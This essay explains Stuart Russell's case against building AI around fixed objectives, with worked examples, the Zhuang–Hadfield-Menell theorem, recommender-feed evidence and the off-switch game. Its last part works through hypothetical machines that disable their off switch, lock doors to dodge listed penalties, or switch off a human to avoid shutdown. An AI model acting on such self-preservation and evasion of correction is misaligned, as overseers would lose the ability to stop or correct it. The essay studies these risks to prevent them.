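# Stuart Russell's argument against building AI to pursue fixed objectives

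## What the standard model is and how Russell came to reject it

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use. For about a decade he has argued that the field's basic approach, which he taught to a generation of students, is mistaken. In this approach, researchers decide what a machine should achieve, write this down as an objective, and build the machine to achieve it as well as possible. Russell thinks people will almost never get the objective right, that the error does more harm as machines become more capable, and that a capable machine will have reason to stop anyone from correcting it. He proposes machines that serve what people want without knowing in advance what that is.

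Russell calls the existing way of building AI the *standard model*. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) starts its definition with an agent, which is anything that perceives and acts, such as a robot, a person, a company or a thermostat. In this model, the better a machine is at choosing actions that are likely to achieve its objectives, the more intelligent it is. People supply the objectives and the machine pursues them. The objectives are fixed, meaning they stay the same while the machine runs, and known, meaning the machine has a complete statement of them.

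A car's route planner illustrates the standard model. Its programmers specify an objective, which consists of a cost function and a test for success. The cost function assigns a number to every trip, such as one point per minute of driving, and the test checks whether the car has reached the address. The program then searches the possible sequences of turns for the lowest-cost one that passes the test.

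Because traffic makes travel times uncertain, a planner can compare routes by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 70 minutes on the fifth, while the back road always takes 40. The expected time on the motorway is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38 minutes, so a planner that minimizes expected time picks the motorway. But a driver whose train leaves in 45 minutes should take the back road, because on the motorway they would miss the train one day in five. The two cases differ only in the objective, and the program cannot detect that it has the wrong one.

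In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and a reward function replaces the cost. The reward function returns a number after each step (here, minus one for every minute). The program learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less.

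Other fields also optimize fixed objectives. Control theorists minimize cost functions, statisticians minimize expected loss, and economists maximize utility or welfare. Russell traces the idea behind this model to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. The seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld added the rule of maximizing expected value. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions (for example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C) chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Some early AI researchers wanted to imitate human thinking instead, but the field adopted this idea of rationality.

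Russell accepts this definition of intelligence as an account of human rationality. People have objectives of their own, so it makes sense to call a person intelligent for achieving them. He objects to researchers applying the definition to machines, whose objectives are somebody's attempt to write down what people want. Designers intend the machine to serve people, but under the standard model it has only the written objective and no reason to look for the intention behind it. Russell would have the machine treat what people ask for as "evidence for what we really want", as he told the journalist Ariel Conn (2016) in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*.

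### From Wiener's warning to the fourth edition

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the core point in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that if people use a machine with which they cannot efficiently interfere once it is running, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they need to be certain beforehand that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". He took an IBM checkers program as proof that machines can escape the effective control of their makers. The program learned from its own games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it.

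One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The off switch works, but the owner doesn't know it is time to use it. Wiener compares the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients have sound muscles but fall over because they can't sense where their limbs are.

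When Russell (2017) quoted Wiener's warning to a TED audience in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, he left out its condition. Wiener was warning about machines that people cannot stop in time, because the machines act too fast and people lack the information to intervene. This condition shows how much Russell has to add, since the warning would not apply if an engineer slowed the machine down or monitored it better. Russell needs the stronger claim that the machine itself has reason to keep people from interfering. Wiener comes near this claim in a passage on slavery, where he remarks that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, but he does not explain why a machine with a harmless-looking purpose would resist its owner.

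Russell took a long time to reach this view too. The first edition of the textbook, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) as reaching no firm conclusions. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), an interview with the website Edge, he said that in 1994 he could see that machines smarter than people would raise a question of control, but did not understand well why control would fail. His criticism of the rational-agent picture in those years was that no real machine can compute the best action, even in chess. He proposed aiming instead for the best program that a finite machine can run, which changes what it means to pursue an objective well but does not change the objective itself.

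Russell later used inverse reinforcement learning, a problem he had posed in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behavior that earns a lot of reward, while the inverse problem starts from the behavior and works back to the reward. A driver who always takes a 40-minute back road, although the motorway averages 38, might want to avoid the risk of being late, hate tolls, or like the view. Because behavior usually fits many reward functions, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) first describes the whole set that would make a given policy optimal, then offers three algorithms for the problem. Ng and Russell intended the work for teaching machines skills by demonstration and working out what natural systems are optimizing, not yet for keeping powerful machines under control.

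By 2013 Russell was convinced that the prospect of superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and that November he presented the idea to a mostly retired, nonscientific audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He arrived at his proposed answer the following year, as he later told Quanta Magazine for a January 2020 profile. While on sabbatical in Paris, he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the metro when he decided that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". But he did not yet know how a machine could tell what that was. A few months later, at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, he discussed inverse reinforcement learning with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who imagined a robot that turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. In that conversation he connected the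 two ideas and saw that a machine that did not know what people prefer could try to learn it from what they do.

By then he was also making his case in public. In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, dismissed talk of an AI takeover as a mythology resembling a religion, and Edge collected replies. Russell's reply already contained two of his main premises. He argued that the objective designers specify may fail to match human values, which are very difficult to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will act to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with its task. He concluded that the field had to change its goals.

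Russell then pursued the idea through both research and campaigning. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, gave him over $5.5 million for a new Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, as Conn reported. He and his colleagues there turned inverse reinforcement learning into a two-player game, the assistance game, in which the person knows that the machine is learning and can help it learn. The slides for his 2016 talk *AI: The Story So Far* contain an early version of his three principles for replacing the standard model, with "values" where he later wrote "preferences". The word "values" was easy to misunderstand, and in the TED talk Russell had to explain that he meant whatever a person would prefer their life to be like, not anything "touchy-feely". He also told that audience that he was trying to redefine AI.

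*Human Compatible* set out the case at length in 2019. Russell wrote it for general readers but also hoped to convince specialists to rethink their assumptions. The fourth edition of the textbook followed in 2020. Its first chapter calls the standard model "probably not the right model in the long run", because it assumes that people will supply a fully specified objective. In 2022 Russell went further and called the standard model a mistake, but the replacement was still far from ready. He wrote that search, game playing, planning and reinforcement learning, which make up most of what the textbook teaches, still had to be rebuilt without a fixed, known objective.

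### The argument in five steps

Taken together, these works give the following argument.

1. *AI is built on the standard model.* Russell wrote in 2022 that researchers develop almost all current systems this way. His examples were mostly search algorithms, game-playing programs and reinforcement learners; language models came up only briefly.
2. *Outside games and laboratories, people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.* The rules of Go define winning. No rule defines the right medical treatment, which depends on the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and nobody knows all of these at the start.
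3. *The more capable the machine, the more harm an incomplete objective does.* King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, is Russell's usual illustration.
4. *Such a machine has reason to prevent correction.* Staying switched on and acquiring resources improve the odds of success at almost any task. They are instrumental subgoals, things that a machine pursues only because they help with its objective, and nobody has to program them in.
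5. *So the method must be replaced.* Writing better objectives will not be enough.

The conclusion depends most on the fourth step. People routinely write imperfect specifications, see what goes wrong and revise them. If that were always possible with machines, the second step would describe an ordinary engineering problem. The third step means that mistakes do more damage before each revision, but only the fourth raises the possibility that revision will become impossible. Someone who accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth could reasonably answer that designers should test more carefully and keep revising, though some first mistakes might do too much damage for anyone to learn from them.

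Russell also sets a demanding standard. He asks whether people can specify objectives so that their pursuit by more capable machines is "guaranteed to result in beneficial outcomes for humans", and hardly any technology comes with such a guarantee. He asks for one because he sees the problem as how to retain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves, and a loss of control might leave no second attempt. Still, a reader who would accept AI that is probably beneficial and can be fixed if it goes wrong will find the case for the fifth step weaker than he does.

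Russell sees the risk as extreme competence at pursuing a badly chosen objective, which people themselves give the machine. In the 2017 Edge interview, he complained that films instead always show machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil and hate humans. The common reply that computers have no desires and so cannot turn against anyone misses his argument, because a chess program will capture its opponent's queen without any desire to win. A relevant reply has to show that real machines do not behave like competent optimizers of a fixed objective, or that the objective can be good enough.

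Russell proposes replacing the standard model with three principles. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Preferences here are a person's ranking of entire possible futures, covering everything the person might care about, and behavior includes choices, commands, requests and even inaction. The machine still maximizes something, and Russell keeps the standard model as an extreme special case for jobs so confined that people can state everything that matters. In all other cases, the machine has to keep learning its objective from the people it serves, which, he argues, also gives it a reason to let them switch it off.

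## Why stated objectives leave things out, and why capability makes this worse

The same mathematical point underlies steps two and three of Russell's argument, that people cannot state their objectives completely and that capable machines do more harm with incomplete ones. In *Of myths and moonshine*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will often set the other variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. His wish covered one variable, gold, and left out food, so his food turned to gold and he starved.

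The extremes come from competition for resources. A machine whose objective mentions only x will, if it can, keep trading y for even a little more x until no y is left. If y has no effect on x, the machine may leave it alone, which is why Russell wrote "often".

Suppose a machine divides ten units between x and y, and its objective includes only x. People value both, and the true value of a split is √x + √y. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the first unit of y adds 1 to the value, while the eighth adds only about 0.18. The machine starts with x = 2 and y = 8 and tries to increase x.

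| x (stated) | y (left out) | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

A weak optimizer that can move only three units does some good. One that can move six brings people back to where they started, and one that can move all eight leaves them a quarter worse off. The machine's score rises throughout, so anyone who watches only the score sees steady progress. Testing the weak version would not reveal the problem, because that version does help.

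Adding y to the objective is the obvious remedy with two variables, but Russell doubts that people can do the equivalent for real tasks. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he argues that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are. Economists study a similar difficulty, the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another whose actions don't always serve the first party's interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats badly defined AI objectives in the same terms. Contracts are meant to deal with this problem, yet people routinely leave gaps in them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, list the usual reasons: drafters make mistakes, some terms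 are hard to enforce, and thinking of everything takes too much effort. These gaps are good evidence that omissions are normal, but they don't prove that omissions are unavoidable. For a narrow task, the full list of what matters may be short.

### When optimization has to end badly

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked at Russell's Berkeley center, formalized his observation as a theorem. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Each attribute uses some of a limited resource and has a minimum value. The machine receives an objective that depends on fewer than L attributes, and it keeps improving its score until it reaches the maximum, or forever if there is none.

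Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled. They note that this outcome may not be bad, because some attributes are harmless at their minimum.

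The second result gives the conditions for disaster. Pick any level of utility, however low. The machine will eventually push the person down to that level or below it, whichever attributes the objective mentions, if two conditions hold:

- *The feasible states that are at least as good as any given level form a compact set*, meaning roughly that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level.
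- *At least one missing attribute has a low enough floor.*

The first condition fails when people can swap attributes at a constant rate. Suppose true value is x + y, there are still ten units, and y can go negative, like a debt. The machine could raise x to a million and lower y to minus 999,990, and true value would still be ten. So the theorem requires trade-offs that get worse as the machine pushes them further, as in the square-root example. The second condition fails in that example because y stops at zero, so true value never drops below 3.16. A limited loss can still be fatal, as it was for Midas, whose food could not fall below zero.

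The model also leaves out cases where something people value helps the machine with its objective, because every attribute in the model uses up the resource. Such cases are common in real life. If healthy workers make more bottles, a factory that maximizes bottles has a reason to protect their health, at least until it can replace them.

The result also assumes that the objective never changes, and dropping that assumption alters it considerably. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the machine off. If the machine may destroy things for tiny gains, the safest choice is still to switch it off at once. But if it is efficient, meaning that it gives up a missing attribute only to gain on a stated one, the person can name the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, let the machine work for a while, and then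 name new ones. In the example, the person would ask for x when the attributes are at 2 and 8, and stop the machine when they reach 5 and 5. Each round leaves the person better off, provided the machine doesn't change the world faster than people can react or interfere with their ability to change its objective.

They also consider a machine that leaves every missing attribute exactly as it was. Any rise in its score is then a real gain, but the machine has to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. Other researchers would limit how hard the machine optimizes, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several such proposals. In the example, the machine would move only three units, but nobody can choose the number three without knowing something about y.

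The theorem therefore supports Russell's argument when designers write an incomplete objective and leave it unchanged, but much less when they plan to keep revising it.

### Social-media feeds

Russell's favorite real example is the recommender system, the program that chooses which posts a user sees. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use it. In their version, the designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but includes only the first two in the objective. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, with quality and diversity in between. True value is the sum of the scores for all four, and the squares of those scores can add up to at most 100. If a feed starts with scores of 1 for revenue and engagement and 7 for diversity and well-being, its true value is 16. Optimizing for revenue and engagement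 first raises the true value to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then lowers it to about 14, when those two scores are about 7 and the other two are 0.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that a program built to maximize clicks in a social media feed does best by changing users to make them more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO among the consequences. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the book, he presents this manipulation as something that already happens.

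This mechanism requires a program that optimizes for clicks beyond the next one. Suppose a user clicks on 10% of moderate posts and 8% of extreme ones, but after three sessions of extreme posts would click on 15% of extreme ones. If each session shows one post, ten sessions of moderate posts yield 1.0 expected clicks, and ten sessions of extreme posts yield 3 × 0.08 + 7 × 0.15 = 1.29. A program that maximizes the next click shows moderate posts, while a reinforcement learner that maximizes the total can get more clicks by changing the user. But if extreme posts get more clicks from the start, both programs show them, so an extreme feed alone is not evidence that a program has learned to manipulate anyone.

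*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 discussion in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Facebook at the time, challenged Russell. Most of the discussion concerned whether machines would resist being switched off, but LeCun also said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. The company had also acted against clickbait and favored posts shared by friends. He concluded that designers need a way to change objectives quickly when problems appear.

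Russell replied that this "makes my point for me", since Facebook had changed the objective because it was wrong. He compared the damage to externalities, costs such as pollution that fall outside a company's accounts. A government can measure pollution and tax it, but nobody knows how to price a change in what people believe or want. He added that Facebook, a company that maximizes profit, was presumably still optimizing some fixed objective.

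Russell and LeCun each have a point. A large, well-staffed company chose a bad objective for a system that reached billions of people, as step two predicts. It then replaced the objective, as LeCun's approach requires. Whether the delay did serious damage depends on how much feeds change people, and the evidence for that is much weaker than Russell's rhetoric suggests.

Earlier experiments with Meta, Facebook's parent company, found that replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a possible reason. For seven weeks in 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved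 an index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These users were also 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off, so a study that only switches an algorithm off could miss its earlier effects. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that explain part of the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

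Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Researchers who directly alter the ranking do find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X for ten days. Northeastern Global News reported that feelings toward the other party cooled by about two points out of 100 when people saw more of these posts and warmed by about two when they saw fewer.

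The largest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), came partly from Russell's own center. It tried five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 US election. On average, they narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 points out of 100. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so this undoes two or three years of growth. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Active use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X, so a ranking that serves more of what people value need not drive them away.

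These experiments show that ranking can change what people think and feel, usually by a little. They did not test whether feeds make people more predictable, and they don't support any claim about fascism or NATO. They might understate the total effect, since they changed the feeds of a few thousand people for weeks or months while everyone else's stayed the same. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking. The omitted variable is also hard to steer on purpose. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) describes the evidence on showing people opposing views as mixed, and cites an experiment in which a month of such posts made Republicans substantially more conservative.

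For step two, Russell only needs to show that clicks, as an objective, left out things people care about. The case gives less support to step three, because reach can make a bad objective harmful without any gain in intelligence. As he conceded to LeCun, Facebook's platform was not especially smart, and it had power because it reached billions of people for hours a day.

### Whether understanding a harm would prevent it

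The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the scenario is incoherent. He argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people gave it would have to understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell agrees that it might well understand this, but denies that it would care. If the best plan for achieving the objective harms people, the objective must have left out something they value, and the machine has no other standard that would make the harm a reason to stop. In the ten-unit example, a machine could know the formula √x + √y and still choose x = 10 and y = 0, because its objective is x.

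This answer rests on what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Russell traces the idea to David Hume and illustrates it with a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

The thesis is about what is possible, not which goals a particular way of building machines is likely to produce. Russell's reply to Brooks works because it assumes a machine that already optimizes a fixed, written objective. Brooks could answer that if engineers had a machine that understood people so well, they would be foolish to give it such an objective when they could have it act on its understanding instead. Russell would agree, since he proposes making the machine's objective depend on what it learns about people. Their remaining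 disagreement is about step one and whether the machines people build really have fixed objectives.

### Whether there is a true objective to miss

So far the argument has assumed that people have a true utility function and that the written objective falls short of it. Several philosophers and AI researchers deny that people have such a function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the two were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one would settle the choice, and for many people it would not. A utility function cannot represent this because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either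 equal or one is greater.

The difference matters for a machine that learns from behavior. Many learning systems assume that a person picks option c with probability proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 1 and two options differ by one unit of expected utility, the person picks the better one 73% of the time. If someone is torn between the two countries and would pick each about half the time, such a system would infer that they value the two equally. It would then treat a modest tax rebate as enough reason to move them abroad.

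Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values such as honesty or health, so a list of preferences leaves out why people hold them and how they would apply them to new situations. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to the systems' social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values like liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, it is pointless for designers to look for better weights, because no correct ones exist. Spizzirri applies this criticism to assistance games too, because they assume that a person has a utility function for the machine to estimate.

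This objection does little to weaken step two, because if no complete utility function exists, nobody can write one down. It seems a bigger problem for step three, which measures harm as a loss of true utility, but the worked example still holds under a version of it. Suppose people cannot say exactly how x compares with y, and will only commit to a value of w√x + (1 − w)√y for some w between 0.3 and 0.7. They cannot rank (2, 8) against (5, 5), because the answer depends on w, but (10, 0) is worse than (5, 5) for every w in that range. People with incomplete preferences can therefore still recognize many extreme outcomes as bad.

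The objection is a bigger problem for Russell's remedy. Spizzirri says the trap begins when a specification stops updating. Russell's machine is supposed to keep learning, but its assumption that there is a complete ranking to learn stays fixed.

Critics also ask Russell whose values the machine would serve. He answers in *Human-Compatible AI* (Gardels) that he does not want to install anyone's values. The machine would learn to predict what life each person would prefer, and in principle it could keep a separate model for each of billions of people. An AI that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would respect communitarian preferences in decisions that affected only communitarians, and individualist ones in decisions that affected only individualists. When people's preferences conflict, someone has to make trade-offs, whether that is an AI or the United Nations.

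This answers the charge that Russell would impose his own morality on everyone, but it doesn't explain how to combine different people's preferences. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by three changes none of their choices, so we can't infer the scale from their choices alone. Suppose Ann gains 2 from a new road and Bob loses 1, so the sum favors the road. If we triple Bob's numbers, they describe his behavior just as well, but the sum is now against the road. Russell needs a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and a reason to maximize the sum rather than, for example, give priority to the worst off. Another objection is that some preferences are themselves immoral. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of the last part of his book, Russell replies that following them is better than letting one programmer impose ideals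 on everyone, and that the machine's behavior will improve as people's views do.

Preferences that change are harder still, because a machine that serves preferences could raise its score by making people easier to satisfy. Russell accuses recommenders of doing something close to this. Lanier raised a related problem in the 2014 conversation. When people have grown up with recommendations, their choices partly reflect what the system showed them, and no one has a baseline for telling whether the system is measuring their preferences or manipulating them. Russell's machine would have to learn what people want from behavior that other machines, and eventually the machine itself, had helped shape.

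## Why a fixed objective is a reason to resist being switched off, and whether uncertainty removes it

According to step four of Russell's argument, a machine with a fixed objective has reason to stop people from switching it off or correcting it. In his example, a robot earns a reward of 1 if it delivers coffee and 0 if it doesn't. If there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off on the way, its expected reward is 0.99. If it can first disable its off switch without losing any reward, its expected reward rises to 1, so a program that maximizes expected reward disables the switch. It does so without any fear of death or wish for power, and would do so even if the chance of being switched off were one in a million.

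Russell gave a harsher version in the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In this version, the robot has a button that switches off the human, and the optimal solution includes pressing it. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence does not come with a drive for dominance. They found no mistake in Russell's calculation, but they doubted that it would apply to any robot people would build.

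### What would outweigh a gain of 0.01

LeCun's main answer was that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective, just as carmakers put brakes in cars. If disabling the switch carries a penalty of 0.05, the robot gets 0.95 by disabling it and 0.99 by leaving it alone, so it leaves it alone. Any penalty above 0.01 is enough. LeCun added that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in objectives. He is right here, because disabling the switch adds only a hundredth as much to the robot's payoff as getting the coffee.

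But the penalty covers only the actions somebody thought to list. A robot that loses 0.05 for disabling the switch can still lock the kitchen door behind it and score the full 1. Safeguards are part of the objective, so people will leave things out of them too, as in step two.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate and might build robots to protect themselves. If an attack leads people to destroy the robot with probability q before it delivers the coffee, the attack yields 1 − q, which beats 0.99 only when q is below 1%. This risk would deter a weak robot, but a more capable one would face a smaller q, and quietly disconnecting a wire might provoke no retaliation. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

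LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to resist being switched off once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a single cup, and is a good reason to give machines short tasks. But suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each cup it delivers, one every morning for a year, with a 1% chance each morning that someone switches it off for good before it delivers. It will deliver about 96 cups on average if it leaves the switch alone, and 365 if it disables it. The penalty for disabling the switch now has to exceed about 269 to deter it.

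LeCun thought that objectives would be easier to update in machines than in people, because engineers can modify a machine directly. But updating the robot's objective could stop it from getting the coffee, just as switching it off could. If there is a 1% chance that someone will reprogram the robot to make tea, preventing this again raises its expected reward from 0.99 to 1. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suspected that they disagreed partly about acceptable risk, and that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem while Russell was not.

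LeCun has since made safeguards part of his own research program. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that plan actions to fulfill an objective and are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". These systems would have a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how someone could then specify a target state and have the system search for actions that lead to it. AMI Labs, the company LeCun chairs, describes such planning as "subject to safety guardrails" in a statement reposted by the website Conffab. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that it might be dangerous to act without being able to predict the consequences.

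This design follows the standard model closely, because the machine optimizes an explicit target while it runs. Its guardrails could still improve on a penalty for listed actions, because designers could rule out every plan predicted to end with a disabled switch, whichever actions lead there. But they would need a complete list of bad outcomes and a world model that keeps track of them. LeCun's models are designed to discard details they cannot predict, and a guardrail cannot protect something the model has discarded.

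### Whether most goals give a machine this reason

Russell has said that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine reason to preserve itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) tests claims of this kind by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In any single choice between two options, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one option is survival. Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. For example, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources.

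Gallow does find some general tendencies, including a bias toward choices that allow more choices later, but this differs from a bias toward survival. If an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and choose again if it survives, it is more likely to play roulette.

Another bias is toward keeping its current desires. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and choose between outcomes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. The three possible outcomes are then a with its current desires, b with its current desires, and a with new desires. If the values it now assigns to these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three, because two of the three outcomes are available only if it keeps them.

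Random desires are a poor model of machines that people build for particular jobs. A machine can do most of those jobs only while it is running. The milk carrier has no reason to hoard resources, but it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off halfway to the store. Gallow's argument therefore weakens the claim that machines will acquire resources more than the claim that they will resist being switched off. The bias toward keeping desires also supports Russell, since correcting a machine means changing what it pursues. Gallow accepts that an agent with this bias may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires, but thinks it is far from clear that the agent would try to eliminate humanity.

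Designers might instead reward the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is smaller than the one for the coffee, the robot still protects the switch, and if it is larger, the robot tries to get someone to press it. The robot is indifferent only if the two rewards are exactly equal. Even then, as Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a trivial benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, gives it a reason to disable the switch. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that suggest the difficulty is general. Under a few conditions that seem mild, agents will often try to block or cause a shutdown, even when they must give something up to do so.

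### The off-switch game

Russell's solution is to make the robot uncertain about its objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-authored, model a robot with a plan whose value to a person is U. The robot's goal is to maximize value for the person, but it does not know U. It has three moves:

- *Act.* It carries out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it. The result is worth U.
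- *Wait.* It proposes the plan and lets the person decide. The result is worth U if the person allows the plan and 0 if the person switches the robot off.
- *Switch itself off.* The result is worth 0.

A robot's incentive to defer is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of its better alternative, acting at once or switching itself off. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) discusses an example from *Human Compatible* in which a robot, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob defers, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The incentive to defer is therefore 18 − 10 = 8, which is the average loss that Alice's veto prevents.

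Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person allows a plan exactly when its U is at least zero, the robot's incentive to defer is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad, even if it is very confident that the plan is good. The theorem also assumes that the robot and the person share the same payoff, that asking does not reduce that payoff, that the person knows what the plan is worth, and that there is only one decision to make.

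Uncertainty helps only because Rob can learn from the person's decision. If Rob could learn nothing more, it could replace the range of possible values for the hotel with their average, 10, and act as if that were certain. The same happens if Rob treats the off switch as a random event, like lightning. With a 1% chance of a random shutdown, waiting is worth 9.9 and booking at once is worth 10, so Rob resists, however uncertain it is about the hotel's value.

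Alice may also make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e, which beats 10 only while e is below about 31%. The limit depends heavily on what Rob believes beforehand:

| Rob's belief about the value | Booking at once | Waiting, if Alice never errs | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 to +1,020 | 10 | 257.5 | 49% |
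| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to +21 | 10 | 10.02 | 0.2% |

The first, second and fourth beliefs have the same average but very different limits. With the narrowest belief, Rob has almost nothing to gain from asking, so even rare mistakes outweigh the benefit.

Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. They also consider people who err mostly when little is at stake. If Alice approves 73% of plans worth +1 and almost all plans worth +10, waiting is still worth nearly 18 in the original example. But with the narrowest belief, Rob books at once, because the value of every bad booking is close to zero, where Alice errs most. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any distribution of beliefs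 and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

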